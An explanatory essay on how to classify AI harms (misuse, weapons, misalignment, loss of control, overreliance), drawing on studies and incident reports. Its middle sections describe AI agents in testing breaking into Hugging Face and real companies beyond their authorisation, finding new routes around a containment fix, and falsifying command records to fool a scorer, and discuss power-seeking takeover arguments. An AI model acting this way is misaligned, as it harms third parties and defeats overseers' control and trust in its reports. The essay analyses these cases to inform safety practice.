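The victims are usually easier to identify, and dividing cases by victim can change which group seems to need help most. The FBI's figures on sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, include cases with and without AI. In 2025, people under 20 filed more complaints than people aged 60 and over (11,316 compared with 6,121), but the older group lost more money ($14.9 million compared with about $1.3 million). Neither complaints nor losses measure the fear and shame that, according to the FBI, often stop victims from asking for help.

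Dividing misuse by scale requires deciding whether to measure the harm from one crime or from all crimes of the same kind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT scheme, and counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. An ordinary scam falls far below that threshold, but fraud as a whole exceeds it. INTERPOL cites an estimate of $442 billion for global losses from organised fraud and scams of every kind, most of which need not involve AI.

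### Why some schemes separate fraud from weapons

Bengio and colleagues put fraud and weapons together under malicious use because both begin with a person who intends harm. The MIT scheme puts fraud in category 4.3 and weapons in 4.2, and NIST gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons a separate heading.

Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse Chain" helps explain why someone might put fraud and weapons in separate categories. In the chain, a person acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. Society can interrupt a fraud late in the chain, since a bank can block the transfer and INTERPOL runs a system for stopping payments across borders. If a terrorist releases a pathogen, a late response may save many lives, but people will already have died.

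The case for restricting AI capabilities is much stronger for weapons than for fraud. Anderljung and Hazell support such restrictions when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. They recognise that a restriction may block more legitimate use than misuse. A ban on voice synthesis to prevent fraud, for example, would inconvenience many legitimate users. For weapons, governments can also restrict things other than AI, such as the chemicals needed to make a toxin.

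Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, although its tests had not definitely shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A scheme that guides such decisions needs a separate category for weapons, whereas a police force that investigates whoever meant harm can manage with one category for fraud and weapons.

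### Weapons and dangerous capabilities

Weapons are also hard to place in the MIT scheme, because a model that can help design a bioweapon seems to belong in both 4.2 (cyberattacks and weapons) and 7.2 (dangerous capabilities).

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. They had to explain to readers how two of the risk categories differ. Under their rule, a risk belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if the harm could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident.

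Under this rule, the risk that a gang uses AI to write malware goes in 4.2. A new model's skill at breaking into computers goes in 7.2, because the model might do damage on a criminal's orders, in pursuit of its own goals or through a fault. The rule works less well for incidents, because investigators may know that a person ordered an attack even though the same model might have caused the same damage without orders. It makes sense to record the attack under 4.2 and the ability that made it possible under 7.2, as a hazard.

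Saeri and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap in practice, giving AI help with a bioweapon as an example. The experts rated both among the five most severe risks. Adding the two categories' probabilities of catastrophe would count some disasters twice.

### When less misalignment means more misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that, with AGI, progress against one category of risk can also make another worse. They define AGI as AI that does virtually all mental work much better than people, which is a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's.

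If such a system had goals its designers did not want, it would have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. It might then take control from humanity. If it instead did what its users wanted, it would do so for malicious users too. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI system that doesn't follow his instructions, so research that makes the system obedient also removes an obstacle for him.

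Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the first part of the argument. One is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure. The other objection is that AGI might act on competing habits and have no single goal to maximise. They expect that it could still plan, and would therefore recognise the value of power. They acknowledge that this reasoning is somewhat speculative and would need extensive empirical evidence to establish.

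Whether alignment increases the risk of misuse depends on whose wishes the system follows. A developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests from anyone, which would make it aligned with the developer but of little use to criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment doesn't have to increase the risk of misuse in principle, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do. Refusals also don't protect against the people who control the training, who could build a system that serves only them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore particularly emphasize good governance, alongside technical measures such as methods for controlling AI systems whatever their goals.

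They think a milder version of the trade-off may exist for today's systems. Reliability seems to involve a similar trade-off. Bengio and colleagues found that, in research up to late 2025, AI systems often failed at long cyberattacks because they lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from simple errors. An agent without these faults would be safer for a hospital to use, but also more useful to someone attacking the hospital. Blocking every request about computer security would hinder the attacker, but also the hospital's own staff, who need the same help to find and repair weaknesses.

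## Telling loss of control from technical failure

When a chatbot invents a train time, or an AI agent takes over a computer it was told to leave alone, no person intended the result. Neither case is misuse, so Bengio and colleagues classify both as "malfunctions".

The two problems need different remedies, however. A system that makes errors needs better data, more testing or greater capability, and its errors usually become rarer as it improves. If a system pursues something its developers did not want, greater capability makes it more dangerous. Tests also provide less assurance about such a system because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

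### Three tests

Three questions, asked in this order, separate most cases:

1. Did the system fail at its task, or succeed at something nobody wanted?
2. Did it act against instructions that it had represented correctly?
3. Could people stop it and reverse what it had done?

Suppose someone tells an agent to free up space on a company's computers. If it crashes halfway through, that is a technical failure. If it completes the task by deleting the backups, which nobody wanted, the person classifying the incident needs to ask what instructions it was given.

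An agent represents an instruction correctly when it has an accurate picture of what the instruction requires. If the agent deleted the backups because it took them for duplicates, the deletion was a mistake. But if it had written in its notes that the backups must stay and deleted them anyway, the deletion was misalignment. Shah and colleagues distinguish "mistakes" from "misalignment" in a similar way, although their distinction does not depend on an instruction.

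The best evidence for telling loss of control from technical failure is often the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This isn't proof, because the text may leave out what caused the behaviour. Other signs help, such as an attempt by the model to hide what it did.

How far people lost control depends on whether they can stop the system and reverse its effects. This matters even when the cause was a plain fault, because a faulty program that copies itself across the internet could be as hard to stop as a misaligned one. People may also be able to stop a system without being able to reverse its effects. For example, they may halt an agent in a second but never recover the data it has published.

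*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how autonomous agents lose control, replaces these judgements with conditions that an auditor can check. Whatever the agent intended, loss of control occurs when it takes an action that the operator has not authorised in the current state of its surroundings, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change.

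Under this definition, two auditors with the same logs should reach the same answer. But an agent that pays an invoice twice because of a rounding bug would count as having escaped control, and one that makes an elaborate escape attempt would not if a firewall blocks it. The definition works well for counting breaches in an experiment, but someone choosing a remedy would still want to know why the agent acted as it did.

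### From deviation to takeover

Other definitions are much stricter. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain it, so a double payment would not come close to qualifying.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how other authors use the term "loss of control" and proposed three degrees of it. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

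| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Unwanted behaviour too limited to count as loss of control | An agent edits a file it was told to leave alone, and the user restores it. |
| Bounded loss of control | A serious loss of control that is not both permanent and worldwide | Agents disrupt a country's banks for a week before engineers shut them out. |
| Strict loss of control | A permanent loss of control that affects every nation | AI systems spread through the world's computer networks, and nobody can ever remove them. |

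*The Loss of Control Playbook* found that the literature does not clearly use "loss of control" for either end of this scale. Most of the concrete scenarios in the literature are bounded. The playbook leaves deviation out of loss of control, but suggests that some contained cases may be early warnings of something worse.

Takeover, at the far end of the scale, is a strict loss of control in which AI systems also gain lasting power over people. Escaping control is not enough for a takeover, because the systems in the table's last row might be impossible to remove and still govern nobody. People could also end up under the power of AI by gradually handing decisions to it, without any system seizing that power.

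While a loss of control is happening, nobody can verify that it is permanent. During the bank crisis in the table, officials would know only that they had not yet regained control. Anyone classifying an event in progress should therefore treat the degree as provisional.

The degrees also don't identify causes. One event can be labeled both "misalignment," which explains why the system crossed a limit, and "bounded," which describes how far the loss of control went.

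### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer accompanying technical report. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

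The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off some of its usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

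According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

Agents that got stuck looked for workarounds and discovered that a shared service for installing software let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data.

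Most of the agents already had the right flag, because they had worked out how the test generated it. But they believed the scoring program would read a record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. These motives overlapped. When METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

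The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### Five labels for one event

This can be called a technical failure because the tasks were broken, the agents held a false belief about the scorer, and the barriers around the test had flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. If it was a technical failure, the engineers who built the test and its barriers are responsible, and the remedy is to repair both. But agents that merely failed would have given up or submitted wrong answers, whereas these carried out a skilled break-in. Their mistake about the scorer explains why they wanted to break in but doesn't affect whether they were allowed to.

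The evidence for misalignment is stronger. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems. METR found many statements like this, and no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of its task. A few agents refused to take part. METR drew its evidence on this point from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

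One could object to this label because OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and METR notes that agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO", and the first accepted this as authorisation. That agent arguably misjudged who could give permission, which is closer to a mistake, but this does not excuse the agents that started the attack.

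If an incident is labelled misalignment, responsibility falls mainly on the people who trained the model. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. The company now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate such incidents more systematically, including what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

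The evidence for this label took a month to appear. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Anyone classifying the incident from that article would have labeled it a "mistake", then had to change the label when METR published its findings on 26 August. An incident record should therefore include the date of each label and the evidence for it.

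Those who classify the attack as "loss of control" can point out that no person directed it and that OpenAI did not stop it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, and by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The incident plainly meets the definition of loss of control in *The Missing Boundary*.

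On the more demanding definitions, the event was not a loss of control, because people regained control within days. OpenAI had reported shutting down the related models by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. The known damage was limited, so on Apollo's scale the event was probably a deviation, although a severe one. OpenAI's term, "warning shot", fits this reading. Luck may have helped, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Not everything could be reversed, since changing a stolen password does not recover copied data. Calling the event a deviation directs attention to the executives who decide which models to run and how securely to contain them.

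For Hugging Face, this was a security breach. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The breach was therefore not misuse, because no person's plan required the harm. The term "security breach" describes what happened to the victim without specifying the cause. It draws attention first to OpenAI as the source of the intrusion, and then to whoever left working passwords on the public internet or wrote the vulnerable software.

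Finally, there is operator error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that the company missed or failed to act on:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
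- In early July, the leaders who handled an outage caused by the agents did not understand the significance of the message board, and testing soon resumed.

OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought of many models in training, but not in these tests. The agents also had no obvious way to raise an alarm. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Under this label, managers and security staff are responsible, and the remedies are clearer rules for stopping a run and better channels for reporting trouble.

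Operator error and misalignment are compatible explanations here. In the experiment behind *The Missing Boundary*, researchers varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity for unsafe action across 1,800 agent runs. Unauthorised effects appeared only when weakened constraints coincided with a workable opportunity. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which describes the experiment, interprets this as a combination of a disposition to act and an environment that permits it. Training shapes the disposition and operators control the environment, so at OpenAI both the people who trained the model and the operators contributed.

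A scheme that allows several labels should record misalignment as the cause, operator error as a contributing cause and a security breach as the harm. If only one label is allowed, misalignment is the best choice because agents recognised a limit and crossed it. However, a reader who saw only "misalignment" might not ask why nobody stopped the tests in June.

### Anthropic's incidents and a chatbot's error

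OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to use fictional targets, but a faulty set-up gave the models access to the internet.

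From the outside, these incidents look much like the Hugging Face break-in. The main difference is what the models understood. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is a practice target has misread its situation, so "mistake" is accurate on this point.

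The label could change partway through an incident. If a model stopped when it noticed evidence that its target was real, the whole incident was a mistake, but if it understood this and carried on, its later actions were misaligned. Paganini writes that the three models behaved differently once there was such evidence, so the three incidents may need different labels even though they had the same kind of cause.

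The table compares both cases with an ordinary error, in which a chatbot gives a visitor the wrong opening hours for a museum.

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | Wrong opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system fail, or succeed at something unwanted? | It succeeded at a break-in. | It succeeded at break-ins, but against real targets. | It failed. |
| Did it act against instructions it had represented correctly? | Yes, in many agents | Not at first, and possibly later | No |
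| Could people stop and reverse it? | They stopped it after several days but could not undo the copying. | They could have, but the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. | Yes, by correcting the answer |
| Best single label | Misalignment | Operator error | Technical failure |

Anthropic seems to accept most of the responsibility. An outside partner was involved in the tests, but the company says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

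Incident databases may not preserve these distinctions. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the unauthorised access to a "malfunction" of the models, "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The monitor warns that its contents do not represent official OECD views. The word "malfunction" comes from the OECD's definition of an incident, but it is misleading as a diagnosis, because the models were doing roughly what the test required and the fault was in the set-up around them. Someone who counted malfunctions would group Anthropic's incidents with the wrong opening hours, and might recommend a more accurate model when the company needed to check its network settings.

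### Are ordinary safeguards enough?

Some critics doubt that misalignment needs special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI much as they have with other powerful technologies. They regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative, partly because they expect organisations to demand proof that a system is reliable before trusting it with anything important. They also think it unwise to depend on getting a model's goals right, and prefer safeguards that work even if those goals are wrong, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each program may access. If they are right, it matters much less whether a harmful action resulted from a mistake or from misalignment, because the same safeguards would catch both.

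OpenAI's findings offer some support for this view. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. None of these measures requires a scientific breakthrough. In the experiment reported in *The Missing Boundary*, the unauthorised effects disappeared once the researchers restored the constraints.

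A capable system may work around a fix. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the known route through its software service and withdrew the shared password that agents had been using. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to leave messages and another route to the internet. Some agents also falsified records of the commands that had been run. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, and at least 96 contained such falsifications. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer and not people, but a monitor that trusted such records could miss an attack.

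This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The July repairs were narrow, the leaders in charge did not know the full problem, and much of OpenAI's normal protection was off. A fuller set of ordinary safeguards might have held. But the evidence that it would have held comes from tests OpenAI ran after the event, when it had improved its monitors with hindsight. A model that had found a way past one barrier in July might also have searched for a way past the others.

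Even if ordinary safeguards are enough, engineers should check a repair differently after misalignment than after a technical failure. After a technical failure, they can rerun the case that went wrong and some similar ones to see whether the system now handles them correctly. After misalignment, they also need to give the system time and a strong incentive to find a way around the repair. Security engineers already do this when they hire people to attack their own networks, but an engineer who had classified the Hugging Face break-in as a "software bug" would have little reason to do so.

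## Placing overreliance on AI

When a chatbot's wrong answer does harm, it is partly because someone believed it, and many schemes classify that part of the cause as overreliance. The term covers several different problems, and people classifying an event can disagree about whether it counts as overreliance.

### Measuring the gap between trust and reliability

Overreliance is a mismatch between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves, so heavy use of a very accurate system may not be overreliance, while occasional use of a bad one can be. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour that trust influences. Behaviour is easier to observe, so experimenters usually record which answers people accept.

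*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The overreliance rate is then the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject.

Suppose a user asks an AI system 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 20 of them wrong. He accepts 14 of those 20 wrong answers, so his overreliance rate is 70%. He also rejects 16 of the 80 correct answers, so his underreliance rate is 20%.

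Neither rate means much without the other. This user ends up with 70 right answers, 64 by accepting good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. Accepting everything would have raised his overreliance rate to 100% but given him 80 right answers, while rejecting everything would have cut the rate to zero but left him with only 20. His main problem is that he can barely tell good advice from bad, since he accepts 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

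The rate also doesn't measure how much harm follows. If the AI were wrong on only 2 of 100 questions, the same 70% rate would mean one or two accepted errors instead of 14.

Some researchers use a stricter measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a user first had the right answer and then changed it on wrong advice. If the user in the example had written down his own answers beforehand, he might have had 11 right of the 20 questions the AI got wrong, and changed 5 of them after seeing the AI's answers. His rate would then be 5 out of 11, or 45%. The other nine errors he accepted don't count, because he had already answered those questions wrong. This measure isolates the AI's influence, but it requires a record of what the user thought before asking, which incident reports rarely contain.

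Published rates of overreliance can therefore differ widely. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. They missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%.

People use "overreliance" to mean four problems: accepting errors, losing skills, becoming emotionally dependent and handing over decisions. The acceptance rate measures only the first well.

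### Accepting errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued against every student's original answer.

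After four helpful conversations, students who got a false answer in the fifth accepted it 96% of the time, though there were only 24 such cases. After four conversations in which the AI was always wrong, 61% of students still adopted its answer in the fifth. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The AI's last answer was also right for about half the students, so the 61% measures persuasion rather than overreliance in the strict sense.

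Showing people the correct answer after each conversation made a large difference. Jones and colleagues report that, with this feedback, consistently accurate assistants persuaded people 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. These are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two later experiments ended with questions on which people felt sure. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice get no such feedback. They ask because they don't know the answer, and if they follow bad advice about a pension, they may not find out for twenty years.

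### Losing skills

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues conducted at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

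The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. The second group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so that difference probably didn't cause the fall. But Zhou points out that other differences may remain, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

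A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had the tool and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial can't rule out a modest decline in this group.

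Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during the same months in which they used AI for other examinations, while the Norwegians did theirs after the tool was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary, in which case the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without the tool but lost no lasting skill. In an eye-tracking study cited in both papers, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on, which may help explain the effect.

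Losing a skill by relying on AI is a different problem from accepting its errors. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A doctor may trust such a tool exactly as much as its accuracy justifies and still lose skill. The loss harms patients only when the tool is switched off or fails, and counting the answers doctors accept would not reveal it beforehand.

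### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot has little to do with its accuracy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence by how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they thought they needed it. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. The conditions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

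People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. This is the most quoted finding, but it does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but could not adjust for everything that happened during the month, such as a breakup that left someone both lonelier and keener to chat. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the slight average drop in loneliness could be due to something like the holidays.

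The randomised part gave less expected results. For the same time spent, people who typed became more dependent than those who used either voice, and people given personal topics became less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These comparisons are weaker than they look because the conditions also affected how much time people spent.

Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot all evening.

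### Handing over decisions

People can also stop judging for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while remaining in charge of the problem.

In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could choose whether to use a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

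Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* reports that participants accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which is an underreliance rate of 7% and an overreliance rate of 80%. In the third experiment, some participants got a small cash bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, they rejected 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, which is still an overreliance rate of 58%.

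Someone who accepts a correct answer without thinking has given up the decision just as much as someone who accepts a false one, but acceptance rates don't show whether people checked an answer before agreeing with it. The experiments also used questions with correct answers. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and does what it says has handed over a much larger decision, even though nobody can mark the advice right or wrong.

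*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a qualitative study of software engineering students, found that some stopped evaluating what the AI produced and turned to it even more when they got stuck. One student who used it for unfamiliar parts of a project said that it "started changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Handing over decisions led these students to accept errors, because they no longer understood the work well enough to check it. The study can't show how common this is.

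### The model, the user and the product

Consider again the man with chest pains whose chatbot tells him that he has indigestion. At least three descriptions of his case are accurate.

| What the sorter looks at | Label | Who gets the blame | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave a false answer. | Technical failure | The developer that trained and tested it | Better training and medical tests |
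| The man acted on it without checking. | Overreliance | The man or, at work, the employer who told staff to use the tool | Warnings, training and second opinions |
| The product sounded certain and invited his trust. | Design fault | The company that designed and marketed it | Plainer answers and a prompt to call a doctor |

A developer has an interest in the second label, and can point to a warning under the chat window that the AI makes mistakes. The experiments suggest that such warnings do little to prevent overreliance. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but students still accepted false answers. The cash and feedback in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave did more, but participants still accepted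 most of the wrong answers. It would be harsh to blame the man for a mistake that most people make even under better conditions.

Some users do deserve blame. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing court cases and then files its next draft unread has ignored feedback that most people lack. Professionals can share responsibility with their employers. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says doctors should learn how their AI tools are designed and tested, and calls for ways to report a tool's errors that add little to their work. If a hospital provides neither the teaching nor the reporting system, the term "overreliance" should direct attention to its managers as well as its doctors.

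To support the third label, an investigator could ask whether people would have accepted the same false answer less often if the product had presented it differently. Some evidence suggests that presentation matters. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with the AI was much more persuasive than simply stating its recommended answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading the user. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

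The user's own account will help with only some of these questions. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong noticed that it was often wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. An investigator should ask the man what he knew about the chatbot's reliability, and look elsewhere for the reason it failed.

Where a scheme allows several labels, the chest-pain case should get both technical failure and overreliance, with a note on the design if there is evidence that it encouraged trust. If only one label is allowed, a workable rule is to choose technical failure when the answer was false and the user had no particular reason to doubt it, and overreliance when he had one. None of the six common categories is called "design fault", but the MIT causal taxonomy can still separate the design from the false answer, because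 the answer would be coded as the AI's action and the design as a human decision, probably made before deployment.

### Where overreliance ends and loss of agency begins

The MIT scheme divides these cases between 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use) and 5.2 (loss of human agency and autonomy). One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the AI were never wrong. The man with chest pains would then have no complaint, so his case belongs in 5.1. The woman who let a chatbot decide about her marriage might still feel that she had given up something she should have kept, which suggests 5.2. Category 5.2 also covers people who don't use the AI themselves. If an algorithm turns a tenant down for a flat, he loses some control over his life without having relied on anything.

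The check doesn't work for emotional dependence, which can be just as strong when the chatbot is always right. MIT's description of 5.1 includes users who become dependent, so these cases belong in 5.1 anyway. Lost skills could go in either subdomain. A doctor who finds fewer growths without her AI tool has become dependent on it, which suggests 5.1. If she can no longer tell when to overrule the tool, it is effectively making the diagnosis, and 5.2 fits as well.

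The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, has no main category for overreliance. It places risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, by which it means society-wide effects. Its other two categories, malicious use and malfunction, don't fit, because when millions of people let AI choose what they read, write and decide, usually no criminal is involved and the systems may be working as intended. The harm also builds up across many people and decisions, since one person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has lost nothing important.

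As a result, the report by Bengio and colleagues splits what many people would call overreliance between two categories. The false diagnosis counts as a malfunction, while the habit of consulting a chatbot before a doctor would count as a systemic risk. A reader who wants to know how seriously governments take overreliance would have to read both parts.

### Is overreliance a neglected category?

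Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, define overreliance as delegating tasks to AI at the expense of one's own abilities, so it can be harmful even if every answer is right. They think AI developers and technical researchers have largely ignored two consequences of overreliance, deskilling and addiction.

They searched for keywords in documents about seven families of AI models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, published between 2022 and 2025. Hate speech, dangerous content and malicious use came up from early on, while cognitive and mental health received much less attention. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading technical AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 were about cognitive and mental health, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general. They found no papers on deskilling at these conferences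 and only two on addiction.

The figure of 10 depends on the search terms. The terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could have missed papers on "automation bias" or "appropriate reliance". Chalkidis and Søgaard did not check the papers by hand, because there were too many, and they claim only to show the general trend. The gap is large enough that it would remain even if the search missed many papers. But the search mainly covered technical conferences, and much of the research on overreliance appears in medical journals and at conferences on how people use computers. The search is therefore better evidence that the people who build AI models neglect the subject than that nobody studies it.

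Overreliance has been neglected even though existing schemes have a place for it. DeepMind's 2021 list already had a heading for harms from human-computer interaction, and Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves use the MIT scheme to map the field. One convincing explanation they give is that these harms are hard to see. A tester can recognise a racist answer by reading it, but dependence shows up only over many conversations, each of which may look harmless. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suspect that companies have little reason to discourage use of their own products. They admit that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

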